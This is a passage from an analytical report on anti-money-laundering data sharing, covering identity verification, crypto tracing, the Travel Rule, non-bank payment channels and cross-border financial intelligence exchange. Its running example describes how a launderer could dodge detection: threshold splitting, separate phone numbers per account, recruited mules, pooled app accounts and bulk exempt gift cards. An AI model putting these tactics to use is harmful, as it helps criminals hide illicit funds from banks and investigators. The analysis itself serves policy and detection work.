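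That design works only after someone has confirmed a fraud. The invented people in the 240-account example borrow nothing and never default, so their devices could stay in the shared store for years without being flagged. Testing on artificial records is also risky. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) found that current software for generating them does not preserve the behavioural patterns that fraud detection relies on, including signals that connect several accounts.

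### Checking with the government

A US bank can use the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service* to check whether an applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number match. The applicant must give written consent, which can be electronic. The service returns a yes or no in real time and indicates whether the agency has a record of the person's death. Since 2025 it has also shown which detail failed to match. In *eCBSV is Giving Us More Data*, a post for a fraud-detection company that uses the service, Kratovil (2025) argues that this helps banks tell typing errors from more suspicious cases.

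The service should detect an invented name paired with a real Social Security number, but it cannot detect an applicant who submits another person's complete and correct details. The Social Security Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* cautions that a match does not prove that applicants are who they claim to be. The result also does not show a bank whether the applicant's phone number has appeared at several other lenders.

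A "no" from the service can also be wrong. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed 16 companies for *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024). Ten complained that an unexplained "no" could mean fraud, a typing error or another name the person used. In *Numident Verification Systems* (2026), the Social Security Administration's inspector general examined 30 rejected records from related systems that handle death, wage and prisoner reports. Better matching rules could have accepted all 30. The auditors chose the records themselves and did not test the bank service, so its error rate cannot be estimated from this result.

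Banks have used the service much less than expected. The agency projected 1.1 billion checks for the 2021 fiscal year, but its plans for 2024 assumed about 58 million. The GAO also found that the agency had no measures or goals for the benefits of the service, so the service's effect on synthetic identity fraud is unknown.

### The UK's fraud register

Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation, runs the UK's National Fraud Database. Its nearly 800 members include banks, retailers, insurers and telecoms companies, and each must file its own cases to search everyone else's. Under Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles*, a member filing a case needs reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or attempted fraud or financial crime, supported by clear, relevant and rigorous evidence. The member must normally also have refused the application or closed the account.

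Cifas' *National Fraud Database features* lists tools that do more than match names. One draws the connections between cases, and another finds the same face in different documents. If one person had posed for ten identity cards, the face-matching tool might link them, provided members had filed at least some of the cases. A third tool analyses members' searches as they happen and warns of patterns that suggest identity fraud. This could be more useful against the 240 accounts, because it doesn't need a confirmed case.

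An entry can seriously harm someone who doesn't deserve it. According to a Cifas consumer leaflet, members must investigate a match and not just reject the person. But a Cifas post quoted on Wikipedia describes members using automated decisions to "immediately decline" people they consider a high risk. People can challenge an entry with the member that filed it, then with Cifas, and can take complaints further. In one case, the Financial Ombudsman Service applied the standard of proof to a dispute over the addresses a customer had given his bank.

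### Uncertain estimates of losses

Estimates of US losses from synthetic identities vary widely. The GAO's report collects three, and the Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives a later one. Mitek, which sells identity checks, quotes figures from Datos Insights in *What is synthetic identity fraud*.

| Year | Estimate | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
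| 2016 | $6 billion | Losses | Boston Fed |
| 2020 | $20 billion | Losses | Study cited by the Boston Fed |
| 2020 | $1.80 billion | Losses on unsecured credit | Datos Insights, a research firm |
| 2021 | $182 million | Potential fraud in about 3,000 SARs | FinCEN |
| 2023 | Over $35 billion | Losses | FiVerity, a vendor |
| 2025 | $2.94 billion | Losses on unsecured credit | Datos Insights, a research firm |

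The two figures for 2020 differ by a factor of 11. The lower one covers only unsecured credit, such as credit cards. The Federal Reserve describes this as the main target of synthetic identities, so the narrower scope probably explains only part of the gap. The SAR total is almost certainly too low, because lenders record many of these cases as ordinary bad debts. Some vendors publish "exposure" instead of losses. As *Distance from the Truth* points out, one such figure adds up the balances on all the accounts that the vendor's own model flags as synthetic. The total therefore includes the debt of any honest borrower the model wrongly flags.

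British figures are no clearer about how many identities are invented. Cifas's *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports that members filed more than 242,000 identity fraud cases in 2025, but these include the impersonation of real people. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) reports that identity fraud rose 9% in the first half of 2026, while filings for "false identity" fell 35%. Experian, a vendor with its own UK consortium, put 55% of identity fraud in a category it describes as largely synthetic or falsely constructed identities. The fall in Cifas's "false identity" filings could mean that fewer people are being invented or that members are failing to recognise them.

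### AI-made documents and faces

AI can produce a convincing identity card and a matching face for a video check. Cifas reported in 2026 that criminals were using AI to create fake documents and synthetic identities quickly and in large numbers. Most of the figures on this kind of fraud come from companies that sell identity checks. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), executives at the vendor Sumsub, reported that identity fraud was falling in volume while attacks grew more complex. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Synthetic Identities and Agentic Bots Posing as Human* (2026), based on 116 billion online transactions in the company's network, attributes part of an 8% rise in fraud rates to invented identities and automated agents.

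Shufti (2026), another vendor, counted AI-generated documents and faces only in applications it had declined for confirmed fraud, so its count leaves out every fake that got through. In Experian's UK data, false documents were the main reason for only 3.8% of identity fraud cases, but a perfect forgery would not appear there either.

The greater threat to consortia may be fake identities that have no details in common. A Boston Fed official told Payments Dive that generative AI can check that fake identities don't duplicate each other's details. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) suggests that one person with invented identities and a form-filling AI agent can now do the work of a ten-person fraud ring. Neither source gives measurements. AI can easily invent ten names and addresses, but the fraudster still needs phone numbers that receive security codes, and buying a separate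 one for each identity takes money and effort.

### When the account holders are real

In the 240-account example, the six accounts at each firm have different phone numbers. The actor could manage this with only six numbers by using each one once at every firm. No single firm would notice anything, but a consortium of all 40 would find six numbers with 40 names each. If only 14 firms took part, close to the share in Celent's survey, each number would still appear under 14 names, exposing 84 accounts holding $420,000. Partial membership is therefore less damaging here than in the search for long chains of transfers. If each of the 240 accounts had its own number, device and address, the consortium would find nothing.

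Recruiting real people makes this separation much easier, because each already has a phone, an address and a genuine identity. Their details match government records, and their faces match their documents. Cifas classes money muling as misuse of an account by its genuine holder. It counted more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). Part of the increase may reflect better reporting, since Cifas had recently introduced a new filing category for mules.

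A properly registered company also passes a check that it exists. If the actor used the same director for 30 companies, a bank could connect them through the company register. A shared address is weaker evidence, because one office-services firm may provide an address to hundreds of unrelated businesses. If each company has a different, willing director, the companies look like unrelated small firms in the register.

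Firms would then have to look at what happens after the accounts open. If the actor logs in to 50 mules' accounts from one computer, a consortium that collects login data could link them, even though every application was truthful. If the mules instead make each payment on their own phones, following instructions sent by message, the evidence of common control is in those messages, which banks don't have but a social media company might.

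## Coordination between crypto exchanges and the Travel Rule

A bank knows its customers but cannot see where their money goes after the next transfer. On a public blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, anyone can follow a payment through any number of addresses, but the ledger does not name the people who control them.

Crypto exchanges hold many of the names missing from the blockchain, because AML rules require them to identify their customers. They also keep most trading off the blockchain. If Omar deposits $5,000 of ether at an exchange and swaps it for another customer's bitcoin, the exchange just updates its own database. The blockchain records only the deposit, so outsiders cannot tell what Omar now owns.

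### Address clustering

One person can create any number of addresses for free. Address clustering is the work of deciding which of them have the same owner.

Bitcoin addresses are fairly easy to group by owner because a wallet spends its money in whole lumps, like banknotes. Suppose a wallet has 0.5 bitcoin at one address and 0.3 at another, and its owner pays someone 0.7. The wallet has to spend both lumps, which takes the secret key for each address, so the same person probably controls both. The remaining 0.1, minus a fee, returns as change, usually to a new address that analysts can often recognise and add to the cluster. If the owner later spends the change together with money from a fourth address, the cluster grows to four addresses.

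A coinjoin defeats this method by combining several people's payments in one transaction. An analyst who fails to recognise it will treat strangers as one owner, and a single mistake can merge two large clusters. Clustering accuracy is hard to measure because outsiders rarely learn who owns an address.

On Ethereum, a payment normally comes from one address, so analysts need other clues. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address and then moves the money to a main wallet. If ten private wallets pay into one deposit address, the wallets may belong to that address's customer or to ten people who owe the customer money. The exchange can identify the customer.

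Combining public transfers with exchange records can connect holdings at different exchanges. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) examined an address at the exchange Binance that the US Treasury had attributed to a money launderer for the Sinaloa drug cartel. Nearly all of its funding, more than $700,000, came from accounts at another exchange, Coinbase. The journalists could trace the money between the exchanges, but only Coinbase could look up who held the sending accounts.

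Suppose the actor in the running example keeps the $1.2 million in crypto, in 240 accounts at 40 exchanges, and funds them all from one private wallet. The ledger would show that wallet paying 240 addresses. An analytics firm that recognised them as deposit addresses could add up the payments without knowing any names. Nobody can do this with ordinary bank transfers unless the banks pool their data. But if the actor bought the coins at a large exchange and withdrew them directly to the 240 addresses, the payments would come from a wallet that the exchange uses for all its customers, and outsiders would see what looked like 240 unrelated withdrawals.

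### A transfer under the Travel Rule

The Travel Rule requires identifying information about the sender and recipient to accompany a transfer. It first applied to bank payments, and FATF extended it to crypto firms in 2019. In its latest annual update on crypto rules, FATF (2026) describes a duty to obtain, hold and transmit this information "immediately and securely".

Suppose Maria asks Exchange A to send $5,000 in crypto to Omar's address at Exchange B. The address doesn't show who hosts it, so Exchange A must first find out. It can ask Maria, look for a label in an analytics database, or query a messaging network to see whether a member recognises the address. A new deposit address may have no history, so the database often has no label for it. Exchange A also has to check that Exchange B is a firm it can safely deal with and trust with personal data.

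Exchange A then sends Exchange B a private message, separate from the blockchain payment. The message contains Maria's name, her account or wallet address, and another identifying detail, such as her home address or date of birth. It also contains Omar's name and wallet address. Exchange B checks that it controls Omar's wallet address and that the account belongs to him, and compares Maria's name with sanctions lists.

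If everything matches, Exchange B accepts and Exchange A releases the coins. If the account belongs to someone else, Exchange B can reject the message, and Exchange A can cancel the payment or ask Maria for an explanation.

Coins that arrive before the message, or without one, are harder to deal with. Exchange B cannot refuse a payment that is already on the blockchain. It can either send the coins back or hold them, without crediting Omar's account, while it asks for the missing details. Sending them back carries some risk, because they might go to a thief or to a shared wallet whose operator cannot match them to Maria.

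### Thresholds and messages that don't connect

FATF lets countries set a Travel Rule threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. Firms must still collect names and wallet addresses for smaller transfers, but they don't have to verify them unless the transfer is suspicious. The US threshold is $3,000, so Maria could stay below it by sending two payments of $2,500, although an exchange that noticed the split might report it. The EU has applied its rule to transfers of any size between crypto firms since December 2024.

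Exchanges also need a way to deliver the message, and several competing networks do this. Most use the same format for names and addresses, but a shared format is not enough for networks with different members and security rules to exchange messages. When South Korea's rule took effect in March 2022, its exchanges were split between two systems, VerifyVASP and CODE. Customers of Upbit, the largest exchange, could not send larger sums directly to its main rivals for about a month, until the systems were connected.

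Countries also began applying the Travel Rule at different times, which the industry calls the sunrise problem. If Exchange B is in a country without the rule, it may have no system for receiving Maria's details and no legal reason to build one. Exchange A must then refuse the transfer, collect the information some other way, or proceed without it.

### Many laws, little enforcement

The gap has narrowed quickly, according to the surveys in FATF's update:

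| Survey | Law passed | Law in progress | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 (39%) | 27 (30%) | 28 (31%) |
| 2024 | 65 (69%) | 15 (16%) | 14 (15%) |
| 2025 | 85 (73%) | 14 (12%) | 18 (15%) |
| 2026 | 91 (83%) | 11 (10%) | 7 (6%) |

The latest increase in the share of countries with a law is partly due to a fall in the number counted, from 117 to 109. Only six more countries reported having a law in 2026. If the number counted had stayed at 117, the share would have risen to only 78%. Argentina, Cambodia and Colombia were among the significant crypto markets that still had no such law.

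Enforcement is well behind legislation. Of the 91 countries with a law, 55 had not issued a finding or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action over Travel Rule compliance. That is 60%, although the same document's summary puts it at "almost half". FATF suggests that many of the laws are too new to have been enforced, or that supervisors are working with firms to correct problems first. For now, exchanges in most of these countries have little evidence that they will be punished for ignoring the rule.

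In June 2025 FATF revised Recommendation 16, the payment-transparency standard on which the Travel Rule rests. The new version standardises the details that must accompany cross-border payments above $1,000 or €1,000 between individuals, including the sender's name, address and date of birth. It also clarifies which firm in a payment chain is responsible for this information, and requires checks against fraud and error, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply it. The revision deals mainly with ordinary payments, and it improves the information in each message but does not change which institutions receive it.

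### Why nobody gets a total

A Travel Rule message goes to one counterparty. When Maria sends Omar $5,000, Exchanges A and B each keep a copy of the message, but Exchange C doesn't receive one. The message also contains no balances, so Exchange B can't tell from it whether Maria has $6,000 or $6 million left, or whether she has accounts at 38 other exchanges.

Forty exchanges form 780 possible pairs, and each pair would have its own set of messages. An investigator could demand the records from all 40 and combine them, but would need a lead to justify the request and might still find 240 different names. An account that received its money from a bank and never sent any crypto would generate no messages.

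One account can also hide many people. FATF reports that some offshore exchanges open accounts at licensed ones while posing as ordinary retail customers, then use them to trade for their own clients. The offshore exchange may have chosen its location because nobody there enforces identity checks. A single group can also use many accounts. In June 2025 Spanish police dismantled an investment fraud network that had allegedly laundered €460 million from more than 5,000 victims, partly through exchange accounts in different names.

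### Wallets and exchanges without a gatekeeper

People can also hold crypto themselves, in software or on a small device that stores their secret keys. A payment between two self-held wallets involves no firm, so nobody has to collect names, send a message or file a suspicious activity report. The payment still appears on the ledger. In the EU, an exchange must verify that its customer controls the self-held wallet on the other end of a transfer above €1,000, but that check does not cover the wallet's next payment.

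Of 66 countries that rated the risk of these direct payments, 58 called it high. FATF tried to estimate how common the payments are but could not publish definitive figures because the data varied too much between companies. Only 31 of 133 countries collect such data themselves.

Decentralised exchanges let people swap coins through programs on a blockchain. They are part of decentralised finance, or DeFi, which also includes lending programs and bridges that move value from one blockchain to another. FATF's rules cover a DeFi service if somebody controls it or has sufficient influence over it, but supervisors struggle to find that person. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 countries had not identified any DeFi service in their territory that qualified as a regulated firm, and only two had licensed or registered one.

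A stablecoin is a token designed to match the value of a currency, usually the dollar. Its issuer can often block the tokens at any address, even one belonging to a self-held wallet. After an issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial group that laundered money for scammers, the group launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

### Alert networks

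The Travel Rule is too slow and too narrow to stop a theft, so exchanges, analytics firms and police have built voluntary networks to warn each other. One is the Beacon Network, which the analytics firm TRM Labs launched in August 2025 with members including Coinbase, Binance, Kraken and PayPal. An approved investigator flags an address linked to a crime, and TRM's software follows the money as it moves. If the money reaches a member exchange, the exchange receives an alert and can hold the deposit before the customer withdraws it.

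TRM runs another partnership, the T3 Financial Crime Unit, with the stablecoin issuer Tether and the organisation behind the Tron blockchain. The unit helps police freeze tokens. By August 2025 the partners had, by their own count, frozen more than $250 million in just under a year. Frozen money has not necessarily been found criminal by a court or returned to a victim.

These networks share leads much faster than a Section 314(a) request does, but they need an address to start from, so the 240 accounts would not trigger an alert.

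### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026) traced the transfers across ten blockchains. Chainalysis, another analytics firm, put the loss at $5.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Chainalysis Tracks Binance Theft Funds Through Tron DeFi* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group.

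The stablecoin issuers acted first. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), drawing on TRM's account, reports that Tether froze 971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and that Circle, another issuer, froze 823 million three minutes later. Together they froze about $1.8 billion. The issuers' total passed $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026). The US Secret Service said it had worked with the industry to identify and freeze funds within minutes of the attack.

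The amount that other exchanges froze is less clear. EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) cites TRM's Ari Redbord as saying that the token issuers froze about $2.4 billion in roughly the first hour, while TRM's total for all freezes was about $2.7 billion. If the two figures are comparable, everyone else froze around $300 million, and exchanges froze only part of that. An exchange can freeze only what arrives in its accounts. At the end of October the thieves still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion, and neither coin has an issuer that could freeze it.

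The thieves then spread the money across about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains in 40,000 transactions, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to figures from the analytics firm Elliptic reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026). At that rate they would use about 48,000 wallets in the two weeks between Section 314(a) postings. Elliptic's co-founder thought the thieves were more likely to have used ordinary automation under human supervision than an AI agent.

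The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked the industry to block them. According to Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the request covered exchanges, DeFi services and the operators of the computers that run blockchains. Several DeFi platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not stop anyone's transactions. A wallet can also receive stolen money hours after passing a check, and Elliptic warned that "one-off checks and static lists won't catch it".

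Even perfect tracing would not prove that one group still controlled all these wallets. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who follows North Korean hackers, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. An analyst may therefore be following the coins through several owners. Freezes can also affect outsiders. Daodu (2026) notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers.

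EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports that the thieves had converted about $175 million into bitcoin by 7 November. Two weeks later, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that $149 million had been sent through coinjoins and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack.

Freezing has so far returned little of the money. The Korean news report *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환* (채, 2026) gives $32 million recovered against $2.8 billion frozen, or about 1%, though Binance had not confirmed how much it got back. The share may grow, since some issuers can destroy frozen tokens at the authorities' request and issue replacements to the owner. After North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, the industry was far less successful at freezing the funds, and only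 3.8% had come back by June, according to a FATF statement reproduced by Comsure.

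## Payment channels outside the partnerships

People also keep money with companies that are neither banks nor crypto exchanges. A payment app holds its users' balances, an online marketplace holds a seller's takings until the next payout, and a cloud provider accepts advance payment for computing. Some of these companies have AML duties much like a bank's. Others have none, so most of the sharing schemes described so far exclude them.

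### Which companies have AML duties

US law classes many non-bank payment companies as money services businesses. eCFR's *Rules for Money Services Businesses* requires them to run an AML programme, and this requirement makes them eligible for Section 314(b). FinCEN notes that they have no federal regulator like those that banks have. States license many of them, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) checks their AML work on FinCEN's behalf.

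The definitions in the eCFR include in this category anyone who accepts funds from one person and transmits them to another person or place. They exempt a payment processor that only helps customers pay a seller, under an agreement with the seller and through a clearing system. They also exempt a company that moves money only as an integral part of selling its own goods or services.

Suppose a client pays a freelance platform $500 for a logo, and the platform keeps $50 and pays the designer $450. The platform can argue that the payment is integral to its service of matching designers with clients. If the platform also lets the designer keep a balance and send money to any other user, that argument becomes much weaker. Two similar platforms may therefore have different duties.

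Prepaid products have their own exemptions. A closed-loop card or code, such as a shop's gift card, works only with a defined merchant or group of merchants. It is exempt if it can hold no more than $2,000 on any day. According to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions regarding Prepaid Access* (2016), the merchants can have different owners if they offer the product jointly and customers can tell who they are. A card that works almost anywhere is exempt up to $1,000, but only if nobody can use it abroad, transfer value to another user or reload it from a non-bank source. FinCEN's *Final Rule* explains that these features may make transactions less transparent.

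The definitions don't mention game currency, cloud credit or advertising credit. FinCEN does treat a toll-road account as closed-loop prepaid access, even though the driver tops up a balance instead of buying a card. A prepaid cloud account looks fairly similar, so a provider that lets customers hold more than $2,000 might fall within the rules. But a business that pays a supplier in advance isn't normally buying a financial product, and FinCEN's answers don't settle the question.

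The table gives the usual position for each type of company. The EU column refers to the Article 75 partnerships that firms can form from July 2027.

| Channel | US supervisor for AML | Must file SARs in the US | May join Section 314(b) | May join an EU partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-money and reloadable prepaid accounts | States and the IRS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment processors | None if exempt | Not if exempt | Not if exempt | Yes, if licensed as payment firms |
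| Marketplaces, gig and creator platforms | None if exempt | Not if exempt | Not if exempt | Only if they provide regulated payment services themselves |
| Shop gift cards up to $2,000 | None | No | No | Usually not |
| Game currency, cloud and advertising credit | Usually none | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority supervises e-money and payment firms, which must file SARs. Any company in the table could legally work with JMLIT, because anyone may give information to the National Crime Agency.

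Section 314(b) is much stricter about who may share information. eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions* requires every member of an association to be a financial institution that has an AML programme or that the rules treat as having met that requirement. The safe harbour does not protect a bank that warns an exempt marketplace about a seller. The June 2026 guidance lets firms discuss more subjects, but U.S. Treasury still limits the exchange to eligible firms.

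### Moving $1.2 million into gift cards

A US retailer that sells one person more than $10,000 of prepaid products in a day becomes a regulated seller, unless it has policies reasonably designed to prevent such sales. Shops need an internal policy, staff who know about it, and monitoring suited to the size of the business, but FinCEN does not expect them to ask every buyer for identification. A single sale above the limit doesn't prove that the policy is inadequate.

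At $2,000 a card, the actor in the running example would need 600 gift cards to hold the $1.2 million. One helper buying five cards a day at each of 40 retailers could get them all in three days. Every card would be exempt, and no retailer would have sold anyone more than $10,000 in gift cards in a day. The banks would have records of the card payments to the retailers, but not of who held the gift cards afterwards.

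Gift cards are an awkward way to hold money because they work only at certain shops and usually resell for less than face value. But an actor who wants what the merchant sells doesn't need to convert them to cash. Someone seeking computing power, for example, could spend cloud credit directly.

The amount of criminal money that takes this route is hard to estimate. In the Lloyds study of mule accounts, 18% of outgoing payments were card payments, so gift cards bought by card made up at most that share. The actual share was probably well below 18%, since card payments also cover ordinary shopping.

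From July 2027, an EU regulation will require firms that process card payments for merchants to refuse anonymous prepaid cards issued outside the EU, unless technical standards exempt the cards as low-risk. The regulation also bans anonymous payment accounts.

### One pooled account with 5,000 users

A payment app that isn't a bank often keeps its users' money at a bank. This arrangement, known as nesting, can hide the users from the bank.

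Suppose an app holds $2 million for its 5,000 users in one pooled account at Bank P. The app is one of the 40 firms in the running example, so six of its users are the actor's mules, with $5,000 each. The app's ledger shows how much each user owns, but Bank P's records show only a single balance for one customer, the app.

When an outside account sends $5,000 to the first mule, Bank P records a payment into the app's pooled account. If the first mule then pays a second mule on the same app, the app updates their balances in its ledger, but Bank P records nothing because the money hasn't left the pooled account. If the second mule sends $4,900 to another bank, Bank P records a payment out of the pooled account. The receiving bank may see the mule's name or only the app's, depending on how the app and Bank P fill in the payment message.

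A search of Bank P's customers for a mule's name would find nothing, unless the bank also kept a list of the app's users. Adding Bank P's payments to a shared pool would not help much either, because the 5,000 users would appear in a transaction graph as one very busy node, the kind of hub that analysts often remove. If the app contributed its own ledger, that node would become 5,000 separate ones, and analysts could follow the money from mule to mule.

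### Virtual account numbers

Bank P could give each user a virtual account number, so that outside banks see 5,000 recipients instead of one. In Europe this is usually a virtual IBAN, which looks like an ordinary international bank account number. A payment to any of the 5,000 numbers still arrives in the pooled account, and the app uses the number to identify which user to credit.

Virtual numbers can also make one recipient look like many. Suppose a company has ten of them, all leading to its only account, and a customer sends it €90,000 in ten payments of €9,000. Monitoring software at the customer's bank might well detect ten payments to the same number, but these each go to a different one.

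*Overview and analysis of virtual IBAN services offered in France* (2026) draws on a 2023 survey of 23 institutions by ACPR, the French banking supervisor, and on cases added later from the country's FIU. The institutions reported 1.7 million active virtual IBANs at the end of 2022 and at least €4 billion of transactions in January 2023. Most of the uses ACPR reviewed were legitimate. For example, a landlord can give each tenant a different virtual IBAN and see at once who hasn't paid.

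Eighteen financial firms held about 731,000 of these numbers, an average of roughly 40,000 each. That makes sense only if the firms were using them for their own customers. Each number handled an average of about €910 during the month, so few would have attracted attention by the amount alone.

A payment firm may pass its bank's virtual IBANs to a marketplace, which passes them on to its merchants. The bank has checked only the payment firm, and depends on it to monitor the merchants and answer the FIU's questions about them. If the payment firm does this badly, a merchant could have something close to an anonymous bank account. ACPR considers this onward distribution particularly risky but has rarely found it in France. It also found that some institutions could not say how many of their virtual IBANs were active.

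Other services give customers an IBAN with one country's code for money held in another country. Very few institutions offered this, yet they received about 20% of the value of fraudulent transfers in France, as measured by the payments banks tried to recall. The figure covers all fraud sent to those institutions, whether or not it went through such an IBAN. Fraudsters may have chosen these institutions for other reasons, such as quick account opening.

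From July 2027, a firm that issues a virtual IBAN in the EU must identify the person using it. If a different firm holds the underlying account, that firm must be able to get the user's details from the issuer within five working days, according to Hogan Lovells' *AMLA in the payments space*. But the account-holding firm will normally have only five working days to answer an FIU, and the FIU can shorten this to less than 24 hours in urgent cases. If the firm has to ask the issuer first, it could easily miss the deadline.

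National registers of bank accounts must also list virtual IBANs by then. The registers will show the holder of the underlying account, which in the example is the app, so a search for a mule's name could still find nothing. ACPR suggests adding the user's name.

### Telecoms and technology companies as members

The UK is bringing companies with no AML duties into its partnerships. The National Crime Agency describes a case that began when a box of UK SIM cards bound for scam compounds was seized on the Thai border. Fraudsters use such cards to receive the security codes they need to open online accounts. Investigators matched the cards' serial numbers with UK suppliers, which let the phone companies identify the phone numbers.

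A phone company can disconnect a number, but accounts already opened with it often keep working. The companies therefore shared the numbers through Stop Scams UK, whose members include telecoms, financial and technology firms, so that other members could look for accounts that used them. The agency doesn't report how many accounts those members found.

This kind of sharing could help with the 240 accounts even if each had its own phone number, because a phone company might know that the SIM cards all came from the same batch.

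In March 2026 the UK government announced a much larger project, the Online Crime Centre. It will bring police and intelligence agencies together with finance, telecoms, technology and cybersecurity companies, and the companies will also be able to share data directly with each other. The National Crime Agency wants to extend Data Fusion, which now combines data from eight large banks, to other sectors that move or store value. Between July 2025 and the agency's 2025/26 annual report, Data Fusion sent over 100 pieces of intelligence to law enforcement and over 50 to banks. The agency opened more than 50 pieces of intelligence work as a result, but does not say how many led to arrests or frozen money.

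Australia's FIU has included PayPal and Western Union in its partnership with banks, the Fintel Alliance, since 2017. Singapore's announced plans for COSMIC are narrower and so far concern other major banks.

### What a wider membership costs

Wider membership would fill gaps. In the pooled-account example, only the app has a record of money moving between the mules who use it, and launderers can keep using any such company that partnerships leave out.

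Data protection becomes harder when members come from different industries. A phone company or social network has commercial reasons to profile its users, and someone wrongly suspected could lose a phone contract as well as a bank account. The European Union regulation prohibits firms from making commercial use of personal data they process under it. It also stops partnership members from passing on what they receive, with a few exceptions such as reports to the FIU. This protects customers but would also prevent a bank from forwarding a partnership's warning to a phone company.

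New members may also have weak controls or criminal owners. In January 2023 an institution in ACPR's survey reported that a customer had used virtual IBANs to pose as a payment provider and persuade victims that it could open accounts for them. The National Crime Agency found that a Russian-speaking laundering network active in the UK had bought a bank in Kyrgyzstan. So a licence alone is poor evidence that a firm can be trusted with suspects' names.

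The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose five people at each of 40 firms can read shared suspicions, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking one in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. With 200 firms, the chance is about 63%.

But members don't all need the same access. The EU regulation provides for some members to have limited access where relevant, and supervisors can order an independent audit of a partnership. The list of SIM cards was also much safer to circulate than a list of suspects, because it didn't name anyone as a suspect. A bank could ask a phone company whether 20 numbers came from one batch without saying whose accounts they belonged to.

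## Exchange across borders: financial intelligence units and the Egmont Group

Most of the arrangements described so far operate within one country. When suspicious money goes abroad, one financial intelligence unit (FIU) usually has to ask another about it. Many do this through the Egmont Group, an association formed by 13 FIUs in Brussels in 1995. Its members share a secure network. The group now has 186 members, including four African FIUs that joined in July 2026, according to its *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement* (2026).

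### How one FIU asks another

Suppose a Portuguese bank reports a customer named Marta, who received €80,000 from a Singapore company and sent it on within the hour. Portugal's FIU wants to know who owns the company and where its money came from. It sends a request over the Egmont Secure Web. The request names the company and its account, and explains the suspected crime and the connection with Singapore.

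Singapore's FIU checks what the suspected offence is and whether the law lets it help. It can then search the reports it already holds, ask the company's bank for records and consult the business registry about ownership. According to FATF's 2026 evaluation of Singapore, which covers 2020 to 2024, the FIU obtained information from banks or other reporting firms for about 23% of requests.

Other FIUs have different powers. Of the 139 that answered a survey for the Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026), 97 could suspend a transaction and 58 could freeze funds. Singapore's FIU cannot suspend a transaction itself, so it would have to ask the police to hold the company's money.

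Portugal's FIU would normally need consent from Singapore's before passing the information in the reply to the police. In November 2023, a North American FIU asked Singapore's FIU about a person suspected of moving fraud proceeds to an investment account in Singapore. Singapore's FIU replied within three weeks, then obtained the North American FIU's consent to tell the Singapore police, who seized S$1 million.

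An FIU that breaks a confidence can lose its access to the network. AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia* reports that the members suspended Colombia's access after an unauthorised disclosure of information from another member.

The reply is intelligence, so a prosecutor who wants to use the company's bank statements in court may need a separate formal request for mutual legal assistance. One country's designated central authority sends the request to another's, and a court may have to order the bank to hand over the records.

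### How much FIUs exchange

Egmont members sent each other 22,625 requests in 2024. A single request may concern one or two people or companies, or more than 50. Members also made 106,736 disclosures to foreign FIUs and other authorities without being asked. They received 22.6 million suspicious activity reports that year, or about 1,000 for every request sent. Many of those reports would have had no foreign connection, so the ratio doesn't measure how many leads FIUs failed to follow. The totals depend on which members answered the survey.

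Singapore's FIU aims to answer urgent requests within seven days, and it answered over 98% of other requests within 60 days. Altogether it answered 97% of the 1,744 requests it received, and it got replies to 86% of the 1,465 it sent. Other countries were generally satisfied, but some told FATF that Singapore's replies lacked transaction details.

Egmont's rapid-response programme is a faster channel for some frauds. In 2022 an FIU used it to warn Singapore about $7.5 million that fraudsters had obtained through a business email scam. Singapore's FIU alerted the bank and the police, the bank held the money, and the victim recovered all of it within a week.

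Money is much harder to recover once it has left the first country. In another case, a European company reported that an employee had embezzled its money. Singapore's police recovered about $70 million from 15 accounts in Singapore, then contacted 26 jurisdictions about money that had already moved on, which brought back another $156,000.

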